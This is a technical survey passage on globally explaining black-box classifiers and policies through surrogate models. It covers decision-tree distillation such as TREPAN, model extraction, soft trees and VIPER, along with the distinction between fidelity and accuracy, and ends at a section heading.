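# Explaining a black-box model as a whole: distillation and disentanglement methods of the early 2020s

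## Global explanation, surrogates and latent directions

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to data. A developer chooses its general form, often a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then sets the weights so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A classifier takes an input such as a photograph or a loan application and returns a class, or a probability for each class. A large network has millions of weights, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them about which features of the input determine the output. Researchers therefore call such a model a black box and study it mainly through its inputs and outputs.

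A global explanation describes how a black-box model behaves over a whole distribution of inputs. By the early 2020s, researchers had two main ways of producing one. Distillation trains a second, simpler model to reproduce the black-box model's outputs, and people then examine the simpler model. The other approach uses a generator, a network that produces realistic inputs, to find changes to those inputs that alter the black-box model's output.

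### One answer or the whole model

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines interpretability as global when a person can follow the entire reasoning that leads to all the possible outcomes, and as local when a person can understand only the reasons for one specific decision. The survey cites the case of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A local explanation of one photograph would highlight the snow in it. Whether the classifier also relies on snow in other photographs is a global question, and a person with only local explanations would need a great many of them to answer it.

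*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) separates post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model that people cannot read, from models that are explainable by design. The usual readable models are decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no tests that end in a class), sets of if-then rules, and linear models, which add up weighted features. Even these stop being readable when they grow large, and researchers commonly use size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, as a rough measure of how hard a model is to read. Distillation and the search for latent directions are normally post hoc and leave the black-box model unchanged.

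### Levels of access

The term "black box" has two meanings in this literature. Guidotti and colleagues call a model a black box when people cannot understand its reasoning. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use the term when the user cannot see the model's weights and architecture. A large network on a researcher's own computer is a black box in the first sense and a white box in the second. Das and Rad concede that knowing the architecture and weights does not make a model explainable. Anyone choosing a method needs to know what access to the model it requires.

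Some methods need only the model's outputs. The user submits inputs and records the answers, as a customer of a web service can. Access still varies, because some services return probabilities and others only a class. The user may also have only a fixed record of past decisions and be unable to submit new inputs.

Other methods need gradients as well as outputs. A gradient gives, for each input feature, how fast an output rises or falls as that feature changes slightly. Software computes it by working backwards through the network, which normally requires a copy of the model. The method in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) requires class probabilities and their gradients, so "black-box" in the title does not mean that the method uses only outputs.

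A third group of methods uses hidden states, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. One method clusters the hidden states of a recurrent network (a network that reads a sequence item by item) and turns the clusters into the states of a small automaton. It can't be applied to a model available only through a web service, because it needs access to the hidden states.

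### The formal problem

Guidotti and colleagues give the task of global explanation a formal statement, the black box model explanation problem. Let $b$ be the black-box model, a function from inputs to classes, and let $D = \{X, Y\}$ be a dataset of inputs $X$ with their true labels $Y$. The problem is to find a procedure $f$ such that

$$f(b, D) = c_g, \qquad \varepsilon_g(c_g) = E.$$

Here $c_g$ is a comprehensible global predictor, a model that people can understand and that mimics $b$'s answers on the same inputs. The function $\varepsilon_g$ uses $c_g$ to produce a set of explanations $E$, such as the branches of a decision tree written as rules. For a single decision, the same paper defines a weaker task, in which the simple predictor and its explanation need only account for one input $x$.

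The definition sets no threshold for how closely $c_g$ must follow $b$ and no test of whether people understand the result. Each new method therefore needs its own threshold and test, which makes methods hard to compare. Methods that search for latent directions usually return no predictor, so they do not solve this problem as stated. They are closer to what Guidotti and colleagues call black box inspection, $f(b, D) = v$, where $v$ is a visual representation of the model's behaviour.

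Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, call one form of distillation "model translation". A translated model reproduces a network's behaviour across an entire dataset, whereas a local approximation reproduces it only on a small subset of similar inputs. The category also includes small networks whose only advantage is that they need less computation. A translated model used for explanation, called a surrogate, has to be one that people can read, such as a tree, a set of rules or an automaton. Ras and colleagues warn that a surrogate gives little insight into how the network represents its data internally, and they suggest treating its explanation as a hypothesis about why the network assigned a class.

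### Fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate invites two different measurements. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate $c$ gives the same answer as the black-box model $b$. Accuracy is the share on which a predictor gives the true label $y$. For $n$ inputs,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = b(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy}(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(x_i) = y_i],$$

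where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a black-box model classifies ten photographs, five of wolves and five of huskies, and answers "wolf" whenever there is snow. The surrogate is a single rule that answers "wolf" if more than a third of the picture is white. The model and the surrogate disagree on photograph 3, where the snow is thin.

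| Photographs | True label | Black-box model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| 3 | wolf | wolf | husky |
| 4–5 | wolf | husky | husky |
| 6–8 | husky | husky | husky |
| 9–10 | husky | wolf | wolf |

The surrogate matches the black-box model on nine of the ten photographs, a fidelity of 90%. It matches the true label on only five, an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. It is therefore useless for recognising wolves, but it describes this classifier well because it shows the reliance on snow. A perfect wolf expert would have an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 60%, because the black-box model is right on six photographs. Choosing a surrogate by accuracy would therefore favour the expert, whose labels don't reveal the classifier's reliance on snow.

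A surrogate's fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the model it explains, can differ from its accuracy. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) measured both on test data for decision trees extracted from neural networks. On a heart-disease dataset, the trees agreed with the networks in 94.1% of cases and were correct in 81.8%. On a DNA task, recognising promoters (stretches where the reading of a gene begins), fidelity was 85.7% and accuracy was 87.6%, so the trees must have been correct in some cases where they disagreed with the networks.

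Both figures depend on the inputs used to calculate them, so ten photographs taken in summer could give the snow rule a different fidelity. They also depend on whether the surrogate was trained on those inputs. Craven and Shavlik used held-out test examples, while Bodria and colleagues describe fidelity as a comparison on the instances used to train the surrogate, which is likely to make its fidelity look higher than it would on new inputs.

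### Latent space and two kinds of generator

A surrogate made of rules needs features that people can name, but a photograph consists only of pixels. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. A generator produces realistic images from a much shorter list of latent numbers, $z$, which it turns into an image $g(z)$. All the possible values of $z$ form the latent space. A latent direction is a coordinate or line in that space, and a traversal is the series of images produced by moving along it in steps. Over the series, a face might gradually turn to the left, or a handwritten 4 might close at the top and become a 9. If the black-box model's answer changes along the way, the series shows something that the model responds to. It also provides counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that show what would have had to differ for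 the model to answer differently.

The variational autoencoder is a generator with a second network attached. The second network, the encoder, maps an image to a range of plausible latent numbers, and the decoder turns a sample from that range back into an image. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the method as a way to learn the generative model and its matching inference model jointly. Training maximises

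$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the image $x$ from $z$. The second is a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions $q(z|x)$ close to a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve in every coordinate, so that a draw from $p(z)$ also decodes to a plausible image. *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) lists handwritten digits, faces and house numbers among the data such models had already generated.

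A generative adversarial network has no encoder in its basic form. It pairs the generator $G$ with a discriminator $D$, a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is real. Reed and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, write the training objective as

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

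Training adjusts $D$ to separate real images from generated ones and $G$ to make that separation fail. In theory, the game is at its optimum when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the proof of convergence assumes training can change the two functions directly. In practice, training changes only their weights, so the guarantee does not carry over. The lack of an encoder also matters for explanation, because a user who wants to start from a particular photograph must first find latent numbers that reproduce it.

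### Two meanings of disentanglement

Neither kind of training ensures that one latent coordinate controls one aspect of the image. Changing a single coordinate may alter hair colour, lighting and age together. Disentanglement is the attempt to arrange the latent space so that separate directions control separate aspects. Researchers disagree about which aspects should be kept apart.

In the older and more common sense of disentanglement, each direction should correspond to one concept that a person would recognise, such as an object's colour or size. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues instead divide the latent numbers into a group $\alpha$, which should affect the classifier's output, and a group $\beta$, which helps to produce realistic images but should not affect the output. In their introductory example, the inputs vary in colour and shape and the classifier detects colour, so colour belongs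 to $\alpha$ and shape to $\beta$.

The two senses coincide in that illustration, but they need not. Suppose a classifier responds to objects that are both large and red. One $\alpha$ direction might then change size and colour together, which would be a failure in the first sense but a success in the second. A direction that changed only shape might look clean to a person, but it would explain nothing about this classifier. The second sense suits explanation better, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that the features they find "may or may not be semantically meaningful", so a person still has to look at the traversal and decide what it shows.

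The generator has to keep the altered inputs plausible. A loan applicant, for example, gains nothing from hearing that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

### Where the two approaches came from

Surrogates are older than deep learning. In the early 1990s researchers extracted rules from neural networks, but many of their methods required a special architecture or training procedure, and others assumed that each hidden unit was roughly either on or off. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, dropped these requirements. It labels the training examples with the network's outputs and grows a decision tree from them. Where a branch has too few examples, TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy the tests along that branch and uses the network to label those too. Because the algorithm needs only outputs, Craven and Shavlik claimed that it would also work on other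 opaque models.

Distillation under its present name grew out of a different need, which was to make models cheaper to run. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his collaborators compressed an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, into one small model. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), showed that shallow networks could learn functions that deep networks had learned before them. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, then introduced the word "distillation" and trained the small model on the large one's probabilities. These soft targets carry more than a class does: a picture of a BMW has a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, yet a far larger one than of being a carrot. To bring such differences out, they divide the network's raw class scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities,

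$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

and a higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. On the MNIST handwritten digits a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

None of this made the small network more readable. Distillation became a method of explanation when researchers replaced the small network with a readable model, as Frosst and Hinton did in 2017 with soft decision trees. Theory has lagged behind practice, and *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) still describes the extent to which models can be distilled as a largely open question.

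The generators date from about 2014, and for some years researchers valued them mostly for the images they produced. Around 2019 and 2020, several groups found that the latent spaces of trained image generators already contained directions useful for editing. Moving along one direction adds a smile to a face, and moving along another makes the face older. These groups wanted to control the picture, and people judged the edits by eye. When a generator is used to explain a classifier, a direction has to change the classifier's output instead. In 2020, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues built this requirement into the generator's training and called the approach generative causal explanations.

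## Distilling a model into a decision tree

A decision tree takes an input through a series of tests, from the root to a leaf that holds a class, and a person can read each path as an if-then rule. To distil a black-box model into a decision tree, researchers choose a set of inputs, label them with the model's predictions, grow a tree on those labels, prune it and measure its fidelity to the model.

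### From inputs to a finished tree

The choice of inputs determines which part of the model's behaviour the tree will describe. Researchers usually start with the model's training data, but unlabelled data works equally well because the model supplies the labels.

A standard tree-growing algorithm such as CART, which dates from 1984, then takes over. At each node CART tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the test that best separates the classes. One measure of separation is the Gini impurity,

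$$1 - \sum_y p_y^2,$$

where $p_y$ is the share of the node's inputs that the black-box model puts in class $y$. Suppose a model approves 50 of the 100 loan applicants at a node and refuses the other 50. The impurity is $1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 0.5$. A test on income might divide them into two groups of 50, one with 40 approvals and the other with 10. Each group then has an impurity of 0.32, a gain of 0.18. The algorithm keeps the test with the largest gain and repeats the search within each group.

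The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best test at each node without checking whether a weaker test there would have led to a smaller tree. Greedy search is common because finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is, as Boix-Adserà notes, NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

Pruning removes branches that add little. When a tree learns from a dataset's own labels, pruning keeps it from fitting errors in them. In distillation, the model's answers are correct by definition, so pruning mainly keeps the tree short enough to read. The tree can still overfit, because a deep node may receive only a few inputs. Fidelity therefore has to be measured on held-out inputs, and even then the result may not hold for other kinds of data.

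### Extra queries for the deep nodes

Every test divides the data, so nodes deeper in the tree receive fewer examples. If a researcher starts with 400 examples and the tests split them evenly, about 12 remain at each node five levels down, which is too few for choosing a good test. In distillation, unlike in ordinary learning, the algorithm can generate more inputs that would reach the node and label them with the black-box model, as TREPAN already did in 1996.

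To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples, real and generated combined, to choose each test, regardless of the node's depth.

TREPAN also expands the most promising node first. It scores each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n)),$$

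where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 20% of the inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.02. A node that receives only 5% but agrees on half of them scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it first. Its tests can take an "m-of-n" form, such as "at least two of these three symptoms". A branch ends when the node almost certainly contains a single class, and in the experiments the whole tree stopped at 15 internal nodes.

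Craven and Shavlik compared these trees with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned from the true labels.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
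| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The distilled trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On promoters, where fidelity was lowest, the tree gave a different answer from the network in one case out of seven. Node counts slightly understate the size of TREPAN's trees, since an m-of-n test contains several conditions. Its heart-disease trees had slightly more conditions than C4.5's (20.8 against 17.5), while its protein-coding trees still had far fewer (36 against 155).

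TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a retired applicant aged 19. The network labels these too, and the tree may use some of its tests on them. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead samples from a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the training data. Features are independent within each component, but the mixture can keep some of the links between them.

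The tests on a path confine each feature $x_i$ to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$. To sample inputs for that node, the algorithm gives component $j$ a weight proportional to

$$\phi_j \prod_i \big[F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i)\big].$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the component's original weight, and $F_{ji}(v)$ is the probability that feature $i$ is at most $v$ within the component, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of that feature's bell curve. The product is the probability that an input from the component passes all the tests. The algorithm picks a component at random using the new weights, then draws each feature from that component's bell curve, cut off at $s_i$ and $t_i$, so every generated input reaches the node. Breiman and Shang's earlier "born-again trees" drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that failed the tests. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, that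 approach needs about a million draws to collect 1,000 usable inputs.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the samples per node increase, their tree converges to the one that the same greedy search would grow with unlimited data. The theorem covers only sampling error, so the limiting tree may still differ from the black-box model. They also extracted ten trees from one diabetes model and measured how often corresponding nodes in two trees held identical tests. The share was 0.52 with 2,000 samples per node and 0.67 with 20,000, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for born-again trees. Even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes changed between runs, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting any single deep test.

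The extracted trees had higher fidelity than CART trees in all twelve comparisons. The measure of fidelity for classifiers was the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that the tree reproduces with the share of the tree's positive answers that match the model's. For two random forests (ensembles of many decision trees), the extracted trees scored 0.957 against CART's 0.945 on breast cancer and 0.900 against 0.818 on prostate cancer. On mountain car, a control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the extracted tree chose the controller's action in 81.3% of test states, against 78.6% for CART, so it still differed from the controller in nearly a fifth of them.

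### Whether people can read the trees

Bastani and colleagues also tested their trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a 31-node tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk, and about a much shorter rule list (a chain of if-then-else statements) for the same task. They answered as accurately or more accurately with the tree, despite its length ($p = 0.02$). When asked which part of the explanation applied to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. In a second test, on a controller for balancing a pole on a cart, the tree's advantage over a set of rules was not statistically significant.

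All the participants knew machine learning, so the result may not extend to doctors or loan officers. The questions also tested only whether people understood the surrogate, which can itself misdescribe the model. Bastani and colleagues separately compared the surrogates with the forest on four of the diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched the forest's behaviour on all four, and the rule list's answers matched on three.

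The diabetes tree also exposed a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree classified those with any of several apparently unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk and the others as high risk. A physician knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them had seen a doctor recently and might have received preventive advice. In the data, patients in this group with no previous visit did have a higher risk than those with one visit. A hospital that used the forest to decide who should receive preventive care would have missed people who needed it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself had this pattern. None of the features involved ranked among the forest's 40 most influential across all patients.

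### Soft decision trees

A test on one feature suits a table of patient records, but a single pixel reveals very little about an image. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used tests that weigh all the pixels at once. Each inner node $i$ has a filter $\mathbf{w}_i$, with one weight per pixel, and a bias $b_i$. It sends the input $\mathbf{x}$ to the right with probability

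$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}},$$

and to the left with probability $1 - p_i(\mathbf{x})$. A larger $\beta$ makes the decision sharper. Each leaf $\ell$ has one learned number $\phi^\ell_k$ for every class $k$, and these numbers give its distribution over the classes:

$$Q^\ell_k = \frac{\exp(\phi^\ell_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\phi^\ell_{k'})}.$$

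Each leaf gives the same distribution for every input, so Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots". The input affects only the probability of reaching each leaf. This path probability, $P^\ell(\mathbf{x})$, is the product of the probabilities of the branches leading to leaf $\ell$.

Take a tree with two levels of tests. For some input, the root sends it right with probability 0.9, the right child sends it right with probability 0.7, and the left child is undecided at 0.5. The four path probabilities are

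| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right, right | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| right, left | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 |
| left, right | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| left, left | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |

Suppose these leaves give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5. The prediction can come from the most probable leaf, which gives 0.9, or from the average over all leaves weighted by path probability, which gives about 0.67. Averaging was slightly more accurate in Frosst and Hinton's tests, but the explanation must then include every filter in the tree. They used the most probable leaf, so an explanation lists only the filters on one path and the branch taken at each, which in a tree of depth 8 means 8 of the 255 filters.

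Training fixes the size of the tree in advance and adjusts all the filters and leaves together by gradient descent. The printed loss for an input with target probabilities $T_k$ is

$$-\log\Big(\sum_\ell P^\ell(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k\Big),$$

which cannot be right. A probability is at most 1, so $\log Q^\ell_k$ is never positive, and the outer logarithm has to act on a number that is zero or negative. The accompanying text describes the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target, weighted by path probability, and that is

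$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k.$$

If the target in the example assigns class A a probability of 1, this loss is about 0.57. Most of it comes from the second leaf, which receives 27% of the weight and gives class A a probability of only 0.2. Training can lower the loss by changing that leaf's distribution or by routing similar inputs to other leaves.

Left to itself, training tended to get stuck with nodes that sent almost everything to one side. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for imbalance. For each node they calculate $\alpha_i$, the average probability of turning right, in which each input counts in proportion to its probability of reaching the node. The penalty is

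$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big[0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1 - \alpha_i)\big].$$

The penalty on a node is $0.69\lambda$ for an even split and $1.20\lambda$ for a 90:10 split. Even splits make sense near the root but less so lower down, where a node may have to separate a common class from a rare one. The penalty worked best when its strength $\lambda$ halved with each level of the tree, in proportion to $2^{-d}$ at depth $d$. Deep nodes also receive few examples in each training batch, so Frosst and Hinton estimated $\alpha_i$ there from a running average over a longer period.

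In all three tests, the distilled trees were more accurate than trees trained on the labels alone. The MNIST and Connect4 trees had depth 8 and the Letter trees depth 9.

| Dataset | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 (outcome of a board game) | 78.63% | 80.60% | – |
| Letter (measurements of printed capitals) | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

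These figures are all accuracies, and Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity. They meant the tree to replace the network, so accuracy was the right measure. On MNIST they also trained the tree on a mixture of the network's outputs and the true labels. Where the network is wrong, the true labels pull the tree away from the network's answer, which makes the tree a better replacement for the network but a worse explanation of it.

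If both models were tested on the same images, their accuracies set limits on the fidelity. On MNIST the network is wrong on 0.79% of the images and the tree on 3.24%. The two disagree on at least $3.24 - 0.79 = 2.45\%$ of the images, if the tree repeats all of the network's mistakes, and on at most $3.24 + 0.79 = 4.03\%$, if they never err on the same image. Fidelity is therefore between 95.97% and 97.55%. That is high, but the tree may still reproduce none of the network's mistakes, which are often the cases that most need explaining. On Letter the same calculation gives a disagreement of between 14.9% and 23.1%, too much for the tree to count as a description of the ensemble.

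Some of the filters are easy to interpret. In a tree of depth 4 trained on MNIST, one node only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its filter detected ink in the two places where an 8 closes and a 3 stays open. The root of the Connect4 tree separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton did not test the filters on users. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites user studies in which ordinary trees were more interpretable than "oblique" trees, which, like the soft tree, combine several features in each test.

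### Why control policies are harder to distil

A policy is a model that chooses an action in each state of a changing situation, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The obvious way to distil a policy, called behaviour cloning, is to record the states that the original policy (the teacher) visits and fit a tree to the teacher's actions in them. The tree can have high fidelity on the recorded states but fail when it takes control, because its mistakes lead it into states that the teacher never visited, for which the tree has no training data.

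Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, quote a bound for this effect. If the tree disagrees with the teacher with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the teacher visits, its total cost over $T$ steps may exceed the teacher's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the tree can make a mistake, and the other counts the steps a mistake can affect. With 200 steps and one mistake in 1,000, the bound is 40 steps' worth of cost, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step.

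An algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") addresses the problem by letting the tree act. It records the states that the tree reaches, labels them with the teacher's actions, adds them to the data and trains a new tree, then repeats the cycle. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary, because it treats all mistakes alike. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the teacher's estimates of future reward to decide which states matter. It resamples the data so that each state $s$ appears in proportion to

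$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward expected if the teacher continues from $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward expected if it first takes action $a$. The weight is large where the worst action would be disastrous, as when the pole is about to fall, and near zero where any action will do.

With this weighting, the loss relative to the teacher grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$, as long as the learner is accurate in the critical states. The proof does not strictly cover trees, because it relies on guarantees that tree-growing algorithms lack. In practice, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, they earned perfect scores on cart-pole, on a toy version of Pong and on Atari Pong, where they received the positions of the ball and paddles instead of pixels.

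The trees were small enough for software to prove facts about their behavior. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the toy Pong tree never loses, but the verification software found a starting position from which it loses. After they lengthened the paddle slightly, the proof succeeded.

The same paper constructs an example in which fidelity and reward conflict. One policy differs from the teacher in a vanishingly small share of states but earns nothing because one of those states is critical, while another differs in a large share and earns almost the full reward. A tree chosen for its reward may therefore perform well but poorly represent how the teacher behaves. Li and colleagues raise a related objection to DAgger's data: the teacher might never encounter some of the added states, yet they affect the tree's structure. Their own algorithm uses only the teacher's states and penalizes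 each action by how much worse it is than the teacher's average. Used alone, this criterion needs larger trees than behaviour cloning to fit the same data, so they add a penalty for every departure from the teacher.

If a tree of readable size cannot reproduce the teacher's behaviour, no choice of training data will help. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) raises this objection to VIPER and its successors. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees also fall short of the best available trade-off between size and performance.

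### When a tree can be extracted efficiently

TREPAN and model extraction only query the network for its outputs. Recovering a decision tree from such queries alone is NP-hard, even if the network computes exactly the same function as some small tree. In 2024 Boix-Adserà showed that the task becomes tractable if the algorithm can also use the network's internal values and those values meet a linearity condition.

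Let $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$ be the list of the network's internal activations for input $\mathbf{x}$. For any path $S$ that starts at the root of the hidden tree, let $\text{AND}_S(\mathbf{x})$ be 1 if the input passes every test on the path and 0 otherwise. The condition requires a list of coefficients $\mathbf{w}_S$, of limited size, such that

$$\mathbf{w}_S \cdot \varphi(\mathbf{x}) = \text{AND}_S(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x}.$$

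A weighted sum of the network's activations must indicate whether the input has passed each series of tests. The algorithm starts with single tests and fits a weighted sum for each to check whether the network represents it. It adds a further test only to those that pass this check, then repeats the process. Boix-Adserà proves that a network can represent only a limited number of these combinations, so the search stays small. A second stage assembles the best tree from the combinations that passed the check.

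For binary inputs in which every combination is equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and the size of the tree. For other input distributions, it also includes a factor that grows with $2^r$, where $r$ is the tree's depth. At depth 20, $2^r$ is about a million, so for realistic data the guarantee is useful only for shallow trees.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks he had trained to imitate random trees with 100 binary inputs. At depth 5 and with its widest search, the algorithm recovered four of five trees perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs, after checking about 0.02% of the possible combinations. With its narrowest search, it matched the five trees on only 69% to 81% of inputs. A small tree existed for the algorithm to find in every case, but a network trained on photographs may compute nothing close to one. Boix-Adserà accepts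 that distillation into a small tree may be impossible in that case.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a network of rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, into a tree with exactly the same outputs. Each node tests whether one unit is positive, and once the path has determined which units are positive, further nodes compare the scores of the possible actions. The number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the network's layers, whereas in earlier constructions it grew exponentially. Verification was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network for mountain car and twice as fast for cart-pole. The trees are hard to read because each test uses a weighted sum of all the inputs, and Chang and colleagues offer them for verification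 rather than for reading.

### Tree surrogates in 2025 and 2026

Recent results still depend heavily on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares neural policies with unpruned trees distilled from them on ten control tasks. Limited computing power restricted the trees to a maximum size of 1,024. The figures below are average rewards with their spread, and higher averages are better.

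| Task | Neural policy | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| HalfCheetah | 8898 ± 124 | 5023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 3917 ± 401 | 1815 ± 1061 |

On most tasks the tree earned nearly as much reward as its teacher. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which simulate running and walking bodies with several joints, it earned only 56% and 46% as much. On LunarLander it earned more than its teacher, so it must have acted differently in states that affected the reward, which is a defect in an explanation of the teacher.

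Size is the other difficulty. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees of depth 15 had about 1,800 internal nodes for each agent, and trees of depth 20 had about 4,200. Craven and Shavlik had limited their trees to 15 internal nodes. A person can follow one decision through a tree of depth 15 and count which features its tests use most (the distance to the nearest target accounted for 18% of them). But 1,800 tests are too many to read as a description of the whole policy, so trees of this size are mainly useful as input to verification software.

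Better search algorithms might find smaller trees. Some solvers now find provably optimal trees under limits on depth or size, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests running them on a teacher's outputs in place of true labels. The same survey describes an exact method that compiles a random forest or other tree ensemble into the smallest single tree with identical predictions. However, even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard.

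Researchers have also used soft trees for local explanation, where the surrogate only has to match the model near one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that soft trees maintained high fidelity as the black-box network became more complex, while ordinary trees and linear models did not. This supports Frosst and Hinton's choice of flexible tests, but the comparison does not cover a network's behaviour over all its inputs.

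In other recent systems, software queries the tree. *ReasonX* (2026) is a tool for reasoning over trees, including surrogates. It reports fidelity for each leaf, as the estimated probability that the black-box model would return the same answer for inputs that reach that leaf. Users can then see which rules to distrust, which a single average would hide. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent's policy into a tree with DAgger, and a language model then writes explanations from the tree. The reader doesn't have to read the tree, but both the distillation and the writing can introduce errors into the explanation.

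Tests on people have remained rare. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* cites the cost of user studies and instead scores distilled policies by how much time and memory they need to run. Those quantities are easy to compare across hundreds of policies, but they may not reflect how well people understand a policy. The students in Bastani, Kim and Bastani's study did better with the larger of the two explanations.

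## Distilling a model into additive curves, rules and automata

A decision tree needs many tests to approximate a smooth trend, such as a risk that rises steadily with age. An additive surrogate represents that trend as a single curve. Researchers have also distilled black-box models into formulas, into sets of rules for different groups of inputs and, for sequence models, into automata.

### One curve for each feature

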